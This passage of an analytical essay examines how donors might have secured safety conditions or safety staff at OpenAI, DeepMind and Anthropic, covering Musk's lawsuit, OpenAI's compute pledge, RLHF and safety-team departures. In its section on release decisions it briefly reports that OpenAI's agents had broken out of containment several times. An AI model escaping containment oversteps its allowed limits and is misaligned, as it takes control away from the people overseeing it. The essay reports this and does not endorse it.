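A dispute in 2026 tested another reported term of the sale. Mowshowitz wrote in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like Google's new military contract would happen. Alex Turner, whom the Long-Term Future Fund had supported as a student, was working at DeepMind when the US Department of Defense began pressing AI companies for contracts without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a 25-page proposal he sent Hassabis, with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Jeff Dean,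 Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal without such limits.

Google signed anyway, and Turner resigned. He admits that readers cannot verify his account of private conversations. Still, if the sale agreement did restrict military use, it did not prevent this contract. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive a few months later, in August (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), and a condition that relies on one person to insist on it weakens when that person leaves.

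### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, about 28 per cent of the cash it raised in donations. He later said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would share its technology as open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers said he had attached no conditions.

Musk first tried to enforce his wishes by withholding money when he wanted control of OpenAI. In late 2017, while OpenAI's leaders were planning a for-profit company, he stopped his contributions. Early in 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in the new company or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever refused. Reid Hoffman had covered the immediate shortfall, and Musk left the board that year.

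Musk sued in 2024, after starting a rival company, xAI. His main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, an arrangement in which the recipient holds money solely for a stated charitable purpose. Fortune (2025) explained that without a trust he would have had no standing, or right to bring the claim. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. She found Musk's early emails with Altman "highly suggestive" but called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

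If Musk and OpenAI had signed a one-page agreement in 2016 stating the purpose of the gifts and who could enforce it, the court would have had much less to work out.

OpenAI (2025) also argued that Musk could not sue over the $38 million because he had sent it through an intermediary. Many foundations give through other charities too, so a ruling for OpenAI could have made their conditions harder to enforce. In January 2026 the judge rejected this argument in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* and sent the case to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she wrote that the evidence about Musk's terms was still unclear.

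The trial lasted three weeks. Musk wanted OpenAI to pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo its restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied that a nonprofit foundation still ran the organisation and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company, as Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company, partly because it had made the nonprofit much richer.

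On 18 May 2026 the jury found, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He therefore could not sue over any breach of trust he knew about before August 2021. Musk said that he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. But OpenAI had announced its for-profit company in March 2019, and three years from then ended in March 2022.

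The verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They never decided whether Musk's gifts had carried binding terms, so other donors can learn little from the verdict about whether a court would uphold theirs. They can learn more from it about delay. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and undoing its structure would have affected thousands of employees and investors who had no part in the original promise. A court could have granted the same remedy far more easily in 2019. A donor could guard against this by requiring a signed statement of compliance every year, which would reveal a breach while there was still time to act on it.

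Musk said he would appeal, but a search found no confirmation that he had filed. International Business Times reported an appeal in July, but it was xAI's, in a separate trade secrets case. That month the judge appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle the wider dispute. Musk's antitrust claims and the harassment counterclaims against him were still pending, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*.

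### Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, tried to gain influence by buying shares. He was an early investor in DeepMind and advised the company. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. A search found no published safety conditions on either investment, and no evidence about whether he helped DeepMind's founders obtain their ethics agreement.

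Shares have a clear advantage over a grant because the investor's rights last after the money has been spent. An investor can also recover the money. Hodson reports that DeepMind's early investors made a 5,000 per cent return when Google bought the company. At that rate, a £100,000 investment would have returned about £5 million, enough to pay for several researchers elsewhere.

The same sale ended the investors' rights, because Google became the only shareholder. Shareholders can also lose influence gradually. Someone who owns 10 per cent of a company and buys no more shares will own about 4 per cent after four funding rounds if new investors receive a fifth of the company in each round (10 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4.1).

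An investor who fears that AI is moving too fast also has to consider whether others would have supplied the money. If they gladly would have, his investment does not speed the lab up, and he can make his case to the lab while doing little harm, but the lab has no need to accept his terms. If nobody else would have invested, he could ask for a great deal, but he would be responsible for the lab's existence. Tallinn's position was easier at Anthropic than it would have been at most companies, because its founders already wanted to work on safety. For the same reason, it is hard to credit his investment with any of Anthropic's safety research.

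### The promise of 20 per cent of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This is the closest known example of compute reserved for safety research. OpenAI made the promise voluntarily, and no funder had paid for it, so none could demand that OpenAI keep it.

The wording gave OpenAI a good deal of room. Call the compute it had secured by July 2023 100 units. The team was due 20 units, or five a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. Suppose OpenAI as a whole used 25 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that. Over four years it would use

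25 + 50 + 100 + 200 = 375 units,

and the safety team's 20 units would be 5.3 per cent of the total. In the fourth year its five units would be 2.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but any lab that keeps buying computers will see such a promise shrink in the same way. OpenAI could also have left most of the 20 units for the last year, so a critic could not have proved a breach before 2027.

The team did not last that long, and according to Fortune's sources it never received the promised share. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI got some bad publicity and lost two leading researchers, but it faced no other penalty.

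A funder who wanted an enforceable commitment of compute would have had to specify the GPU-hours for each quarter, get an auditor access to the cluster's usage records, and withhold money until the auditor had confirmed the hours. The contract would also have had to cover what happened to the hours if the lab closed the team.

### What gave a funder bargaining power

A lab has to want the money enough to accept the condition. Write *G* for the grant, *C* for what the condition costs the lab, and *A* for the money it could raise elsewhere if it refused, after allowing for any terms attached to that money. The lab gains by accepting when

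*G* − *C* > *A*.

A lab with no other funder should accept a $10 million grant with any condition that costs it less than $10 million. If it could raise $7 million from someone else instead, the condition must cost less than $3 million. If another backer would supply the full $10 million, the lab has no financial reason to accept any condition.

The size of the grant compared with the lab's budget gives a rough idea of how much the lab would miss it.

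| Lab and year | $10 million as a share of the year's expenses | Other sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2016 | 89% | Founding donors, who had paid little of their $1 billion pledge |
| OpenAI, 2017 | 35% | The same donors, with Reid Hoffman replacing some of Musk's money |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 19% | Donors, and possible investors |
| OpenAI after March 2019 | Unknown, but 1% of Microsoft's $1 billion | Microsoft and other investors |
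| DeepMind, 2018 | 1.4% | Google |

OpenAI was short of money for most of 2016 to 2018. Gold and Delouya reported that, according to evidence at Musk's trial, it had considered many ways to pay for computing, including a cryptocurrency. An outside funder would have been in the strongest position to set conditions in late 2017, when the largest donor had stopped paying and Microsoft had not yet invested.

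Musk failed, but a donor who asked for less might have been able to impose terms at that time. He asked for control of the organisation, which would have denied Altman, Brockman and Sutskever almost everything they wanted from it, so *C* in the formula was enormous for his offer. Five extra safety researchers would have cost about $2.5 million a year at the illustrative rate, and OpenAI would have received their research in return. It could rationally have agreed to employ them in exchange for $10 million a year, even if it could have raised $7 million elsewhere.

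Microsoft's investment reduced a foundation's leverage over OpenAI within a year. A foundation could still have offered the lab $10 million in 2020, but OpenAI would have had little reason to open its accounts to an auditor in return. To have a chance of lasting, a condition had to be in an agreement signed before March 2019. It also had to remain binding when the for-profit company took over most of the work, because a promise by the nonprofit alone would soon have covered very little of that work.

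DeepMind's best opportunity came even earlier, in 2013, when it had cash in hand and a plan to fund its research by designing games. Hassabis didn't need to sell, and Google agreed to the ethics board to get the company. The founders kept some leverage after the sale because, by Hodson's account, staff were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. That may have helped keep the autonomy talks going for years, but DeepMind still depended on Google's money, and Google refused it autonomy in 2021. An outside funder would have had less leverage than the founders. To provide as large a share of DeepMind's budget in 2018 as $10 million was of OpenAI's in 2017, the funder would have needed to offer about $240 million a year.

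## Would more safety researchers inside the labs have reduced the risk?

Even if OpenAI or DeepMind had accepted a donor's terms, the extra researchers would have been worth paying for only if they made a disaster less likely. Nobody can measure that, because it would mean comparing the real world with one in which the safety teams were larger. Outsiders can check some of the things it depends on, such as what safety staff worked on, how much influence they had, how long they stayed, and what the same money could have bought elsewhere.

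### What researchers could do from the inside

A safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so someone has to test it on the largest models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei illustrated this with arithmetic. A model with 5 billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion succeeded 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models' average error in predicting text fell smoothly as they grew, so the jump did not show up in that measure. Daniela Amodei described a similar change. A small model tended to ramble incoherently when it lacked an answer, while a larger one could give a plausible falsehood that a user discovered only by rephrasing the question. Outsiders could not download a model with 100 billion parameters before 2022.

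If abilities can appear suddenly, as in the arithmetic example, a method that passes every test on today's largest model may fail on the next. In 2022, some alignment researchers argued that the worst failures would show no early signs, so experiments would not reveal them in time. Others expected to see plenty of examples before any catastrophe and thought the harder part would be knowing how to fix them. Access to a lab's best models is much more useful if the second group was right, but no experiment has settled the disagreement.

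In a 2018 interview, Paul Christiano discussed how much it mattered whether the best safety team ended up at the company with the best machine learning team. His description of the alignment problem suggests why it might matter. He expected developers to have to choose between making AI as effective as possible and making it reliably do what people wanted, with competition pushing them toward effectiveness. Developers could agree to hold back, or researchers could find methods that removed the trade-off. He also doubted that the leading developer would be far enough ahead to take its time. A safety method would therefore have to work on the best models without making them much less effective. A team working beside the people who build those models can test whether a method does this, while a team at a weaker company might perfect a method for systems that nobody will use.

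Holden Karnofsky has since made a similar argument. As Wiblin summarises it, a frontier company can find safety measures that need very few resources and bring large benefits, and its rivals will then adopt them because they need so little. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a personal stake in the view that safety-minded people should work at such companies.

Christiano also thought in 2018 that it would be "incredibly cheap" to increase technical safety research by 10 per cent, but an enormous project to change people's behaviour by a similar amount. Yet he thought more depended on behaviour, such as how much developers invested in safety and whether they could reach agreements. Extra researchers mainly add to the research, and they affect the larger factor only if they change what their colleagues and managers do.

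There is little evidence that safety researchers inside the labs reduced the risk. The OpenAI employee who counted the lab's alignment researchers in 2022 reported that some colleagues had come to care about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) after joining. Some capabilities researchers were looking for ways to help with alignment, and leaders had urged staff at several company meetings to learn about it. Contact with the safety teams could explain this, but so could the models' rapid progress.

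Release decisions are a better test, because outsiders can see the result. OpenAI delayed the full GPT-2 model, warning that it could be misused, and never released GPT-3 for download. These decisions fit a 2017 claim by a reader of Ben Hoffman's that safety-minded staff had already made the "Open" in OpenAI's name meaningless. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for them, because it wanted to sell access to its models. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to* (2026) reports that former staff of several labs said they had rarely seen safety concerns delay a model. OpenAI did cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026, citing safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. By then its agents had broken out of containment several times, so the cancellation is weak evidence of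 how much safety staff could have achieved by persuasion alone.

Open Philanthropy also hoped that posts at leading labs would make safety a respectable subject. Christiano saw some progress by 2018. The main machine learning conferences had gone from zero or one paper each on getting AI to do what people want to a few each. He thought the share of researchers working on safety had perhaps doubled, but said the extra discussion had annoyed some people in the field. DeepMind's hiring also suggests that interest grew, since it struggled to attract people with doctorates in 2018 but had plenty of applicants by 2022. Lab jobs probably contributed, because a student could now work on safety without giving up a conventional career. But AI was also becoming visibly more powerful, which gave people another reason to take the risks seriously.

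### Safety staff and the growth of GPT

Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), argued that safety research and capabilities research did not make sense in the same organisation. If OpenAI's work led toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), competition from OpenAI would tempt DeepMind to hurry and take less care. If the work did not lead there, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and recruits away from people working on the real problem. Readers replied that Google Brain, Facebook and others were already in the race, and that AlphaGo had done far more than OpenAI to start a race in Asia.

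Dario Amodei's later career is the best evidence for this objection. According to his LinkedIn profile, he led the safety team until 2018 and then the effort to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, describes how his safety work led to the larger models. After the 2017 experiments that used human feedback to train simulated robots, Amodei wanted to apply the method to language. He told her in 2019 that he needed a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values". GPT-1 was too weak, so he began working with its creator, Alec Radford. Safety researchers then trained larger and larger models, up to GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters.

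Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer from Microsoft at once, at a time when a few dozen chips was considered a lot. Some colleagues doubted it would work, and others preferred to scale up gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build the larger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, because a lead over less careful competitors would give OpenAI time to make the model safe.

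In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, published a paper on scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model's error falls as its size, data and computing power increase. They help safety researchers anticipate what future models will be like, but every competitor could also use them to estimate what it would gain by spending more.

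According to Hao, Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft with doubts about investing in OpenAI. In April 2019 researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through. Safety staff's work on larger models had thus helped bring in the investment that took away most of outside funders' bargaining power.

Hao also reports that Geoffrey Irving, a research lead on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there in favour of large language models. DeepMind put more resources into them after GPT-3 appeared. A donor who had paid for Irving's post would have funded a respected safety researcher who also argued for building more capable systems.

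In a 2025 essay, a critic of Anthropic's founders called them "moderate accelerationists". The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, since neither Google nor the Chinese companies committed comparable sums until they had seen ChatGPT succeed, but admitted that the essay was not balanced. Radford and Ilya Sutskever also pushed for larger models, and neither had come from the safety team. A newly hired safety researcher would have had far less influence over the lab's direction than Amodei had.

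Some people at OpenAI thought faster progress would reduce the risk because of a "hardware overhang". They argued that chips get cheaper every year, so if developers build powerful AI late, they will have enough computing power to make it much larger very suddenly, and society will have little time to adjust. A former OpenAI researcher who discussed the argument in 2022 thought the effect was real, and larger than the benefit of the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed five years earlier. He still thought OpenAI had been wrong to discount the downside of acceleration, because a delay would also have given the safety community time to grow.

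A simple calculation shows why that growth matters. If AI arrives a day sooner, the safety field loses its last day before the arrival, when it is largest. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 people work on safety by then. They do

1,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.7 researcher-years of work a day.

A safety researcher who has contributed five researcher-years in a lab has therefore done no net good if the job also brought powerful AI forward by

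5 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 1.8 days.

If 100 capabilities researchers together bring it forward by a year over the same period, each accounts for 3.65 days. A safety researcher who spends a tenth of the time on capabilities accounts for about a third of a day, which loses the field one researcher-year, but contributes four and a half researcher-years of safety work in the rest of the time. Someone hired for safety who moves entirely to capabilities loses the field ten researcher-years and contributes nothing. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every year of research is equally useful, but it suggests that what a safety researcher works on matters more than which organisation pays the salary.

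### Did RLHF do more for products than for safety?

RLHF began as safety research and became part of how companies turn language models into products. The 2025 essay argues that RLHF made GPT models saleable by making them only superficially safe. It points out that the 2017 paper presented RLHF as a way to reduce the cost of human oversight enough to make it practical for the most advanced systems, which is also what a company developing a product would want.

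Christiano defended the research in 2023, arguing that RLHF had not mattered much commercially because companies could have made their models nearly as useful by simpler means, such as training them to imitate good answers. OpenAI's summarisation study gives some reason to doubt this, since people preferred summaries from a small model trained with RLHF to those from a much larger model trained only to imitate. But the study did not measure sales, and nobody has shown how much later a successful chatbot would have appeared without RLHF.

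The critics also argue that customers and governments would have made any company with a popular language model correct the model's behaviour. Microsoft did so after its chatbot Sydney alarmed users in 2023. If the critics are right, OpenAI's safety team deserves little credit for making chatbots better behaved. The essay applies this argument only to the benefits, but by the same reasoning the team deserves little blame for making chatbots commercial, since another company would soon have developed something similar.

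RLHF may also have value for more ambitious research. Christiano wanted to use it as a step toward iterated amplification, a method for supervising AI that is more capable than people. A person first trains a weak AI. Once it is useful, several copies help the person judge the work of the next, slightly stronger version, and the process repeats. The hope is that the person and the assistants together remain more capable than the system being trained, and that every version keeps trying to do what people want. In the 2022 discussion, one researcher complained that nobody at OpenAI had publicly explained why such a combination should be enough to train systems safely. If it is not enough, RLHF's main contribution to safety will have been more modest.

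The same disagreement affects the headcounts. The 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI in 2022 included those who worked on InstructGPT and WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web to answer questions. One critic considered both projects mainly capabilities research and thought OpenAI had the equivalent of only about ten full-time safety researchers. He regarded WebGPT as especially harmful because it encouraged others to connect language models to the internet and train them there. WebGPT's leader replied that he had wanted to study truthfulness and how to supervise work that is hard to check. Both could be right, since others can use research in ways the researcher did not intend.

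By the critic's count, two thirds of the lab's "alignment" posts would have gone to work that he thought did little for safety or made matters worse. The employee thought OpenAI's alignment research, especially on systems that humans can't supervise, had a much higher social return than its capabilities research, and that the lab should do more of it. A donor could have acted on most of both views by funding only research that was hard to turn into a product. Interpretability was probably the best candidate, because most of OpenAI's work on it stopped when Chris Olah's team broke up.

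### Can an employee still criticise the lab?

A researcher who joins a lab depends on it for a salary, colleagues and access to models. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to the position of officials who move between a regulator and the industry it oversees, and whose incentives change so gradually that nobody notices. The median American professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, depending on the subject, while Anthropic pays an entry-level research economist nearly three times as much. These figures are not for technical safety researchers, but the pressures are similar. Access may attract researchers even more than money does, since much of what matters in AI now happens where outsiders cannot see it.

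In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In a statement, OpenAI accused them of violating its rules on sensitive information and denied that raising safety concerns had played any part (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Korbak disagreed, writing that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Talking to METR was his job, because he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

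Neither side has published the evidence that would settle this. But the three researchers' fear that colleagues will now keep quiet could come true even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because remaining staff can't check it either. Zvi Mowshowitz claims in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that lab employees already feel pressure, mainly from the culture around them, not to discuss extinction risk in public. He bases this partly on interviews, mostly with people who had already left.

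Korbak's case also offers the best reply to the objection. With only a few days on site, METR's staff needed someone who knew the systems and wanted the investigation to succeed. Employees know much more about a lab than independent critics do, but are less free to speak publicly about it. If the field has both, they can share information as long as the lab tolerates it.

The problem was milder before 2022, because the labs were more open and had fewer commercial secrets. A researcher who joined in 2018 with a donor's help would have had a few years of that openness, and then would have had to decide whether to stay as the labs became less open.

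### Did safety staff lend the labs credibility?

Even a safety researcher who never speaks in public may improve the lab's reputation and so, as Ben Hoffman feared, draw recruits away from independent groups. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* extends this concern to career advice, criticizing 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at frontier labs as "handpicked" ways to help with the world's most pressing problems, even when the work is product engineering, prompt writing or IT support. After the author complained, 80,000 Hours removed one job that it judged had become more focused on capabilities than originally advertised.

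This is a good criticism of the job board but a weaker one of hiring safety researchers, because a donor who pays for a safety post does not have to recommend the lab's other jobs. Hoffman's readers also pointed out that the labs could lend prestige to safety work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute often struggled to get the attention of machine learning researchers, who were more likely to listen when colleagues with strong results raised the same worries.

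Another critic went further and called many safety jobs close to ceremonial, because a few researchers cannot keep up with a company that is scaling its models as fast as possible. He would have preferred labs to hire nobody for these jobs and tell the public bluntly about the danger. Someone replied by asking whether it would be better if labs spent less on safety. That depends on whether anyone would have reacted to a lab with no safety team. Somebody might today, with hearings in several legislatures and outside evaluators in the labs. In 2018 few politicians or customers were paying attention, so a lab without a safety team would probably have faced little pressure to change. Leaving the jobs empty would have meant losing valuable research for little gain.

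### Teams that a company can dissolve

A donor who pays for people at a lab doesn't control how long they stay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen within months, from about 30 to only about 16 by August. Besides Sutskever and Jan Leike, those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jeffrey Wu, a main author of the InstructGPT paper. Kokotajlo thought they had individually given up as OpenAI concentrated on products. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

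The count comes from one former employee with strong views, though the names make part of it easy to check. Some of the 16 had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. If a donor had paid for five more people in this group and they had left at the same rate, two or three of them would have gone, on average.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work repeatedly after that. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* (2026) lists the Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams as dissolved. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the two accounts agree that separate leaders now handle biological risks and cybersecurity, but disagree about whether a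 team still exists. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) adds that Johannes Heidecke, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, had recently left, along with the company's head of ethics and its chief futurist.

Researchers who leave a lab keep their experience, so these departures hurt the field less than they hurt OpenAI. Leike continued similar research at Anthropic, and the work Christiano did after leaving led to METR, which now evaluates OpenAI's models.

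The most recent staff figures suggest that the share of lab staff working on safety did not grow as the labs became richer. The labs refused to give numbers for the column in Mint, so the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news reports. Among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, it found 373 people working full-time on safety, 119 of them at Anthropic.

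| Date | Lab | Safety staff | All staff | Share | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | OpenAI | 2 | About 55 | 3.6% | Technical safety team |
| 2022 | OpenAI | About 30 | About 290 | 10% | Alignment researchers |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | About 16, down from 30 | Not given | Unknown | Staff working on AGI safety |
| March 2026 | Four labs | 373 | More than 11,000 | 3.4% | Anyone Glass.ai linked to safety, including security and users' mental health |

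The 2026 definition is much broader than earlier ones, so the share of people working on the problem that worried philanthropists before 2022 may be well under 3.4 per cent. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its main teams, which is plausible but impossible to check without figures. Commercial hiring is growing faster. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's vacancies and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's.

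The absolute increase is still large, even allowing for the wider definition and two additional labs. The total of 373 people is more than ten times the 15 to 30 who probably worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind at the start of 2021. The labs paid for nearly all of this growth. Philanthropists could have sped it up by funding early posts to train people who later supervised others, but those posts would have been a small part of the total by 2026.

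### What else could the money have bought?

The alternatives before 2022 were university groups, independent institutes and, from early 2021, a new lab. The table compares what $10 million would have paid for, using the earlier prices.

| Use | What $10 million would have bought |
|---|---|
| Safety researchers at OpenAI or DeepMind | 20 researcher-years at an illustrative $500,000 |
| A university group | About five years of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at its 2019 spending |
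| Doctoral fellowships | About 42 Open Phil AI Fellows |
| An independent institute | Between two and three grants like the $3.75 million one to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| A new lab | About 8% of Anthropic's first large funding round |

These costs are documented, except for the salary, which is illustrative. Nobody has measured on a common scale how much each option would have reduced the risk, so that is a matter of judgement.

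DeepMind recruited Leike and Rohin Shah from university groups, and both later led or helped to run safety work at a frontier lab. These cases suggest that university groups and institutes supplied researchers whom the labs wanted and would have paid for. Funding those groups and institutes had a clear advantage while suitable candidates were scarce, because the labs then paid for most of the researchers' careers. But this approach was slow, and many students never joined a frontier lab.

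Until around 2020, while safety experiments were still small, a dollar spent at a university was probably worth at least as much as one spent on an extra post at OpenAI or DeepMind, and university researchers could criticise the labs freely. Once the important experiments needed models the size of GPT-3, a post inside a lab became more valuable, but by then a donor's money was less likely to add anything.

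The case for independent institutes was strongest where the research conflicted with a lab's interests. Nobody at DeepMind was well placed to publish a study concluding that DeepMind should slow down. An institute could also choose problems with no near-term use, but labs might ignore the answers if the problems were too remote from real systems. Knowing how often either happened with grants made before 2022 would require looking at particular institutes.

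Investing in Anthropic avoided the obstacle that had limited every outside attempt to expand safety work, because its founders controlled hiring and wanted safety researchers. Dubach estimates that roughly 14 researchers followed Amodei out of OpenAI. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, enough to fund 248 researcher-years at $500,000 each, which is far more than OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams could have absorbed. In 2026, Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, almost a third of the total for all four labs.

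However, Anthropic spent the money on capabilities as well as safety. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that capabilities were the "central pillar" of its research and that safety work accompanied every project. Dario Amodei compared large models to infrastructure that the safety research depended on. The $124 million therefore also paid for a new competitor to OpenAI and DeepMind, which Dubach valued at $380 billion five years later. The 2025 essay describes this as more racing. Karnofsky believes that a careful company at the frontier can show others which safety measures are practical.

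Several of the founders had already left OpenAI when the round closed, so refusing to invest would not have kept them there. With less money, they might have started a smaller institute that studied other companies' models. If so, the donors' money would have helped to create a frontier lab that would not otherwise have existed, along with its safety research and competitive pressure. Alternatively, other investors might have filled the gap, in which case the donors would have gained shares and some influence but changed little else.
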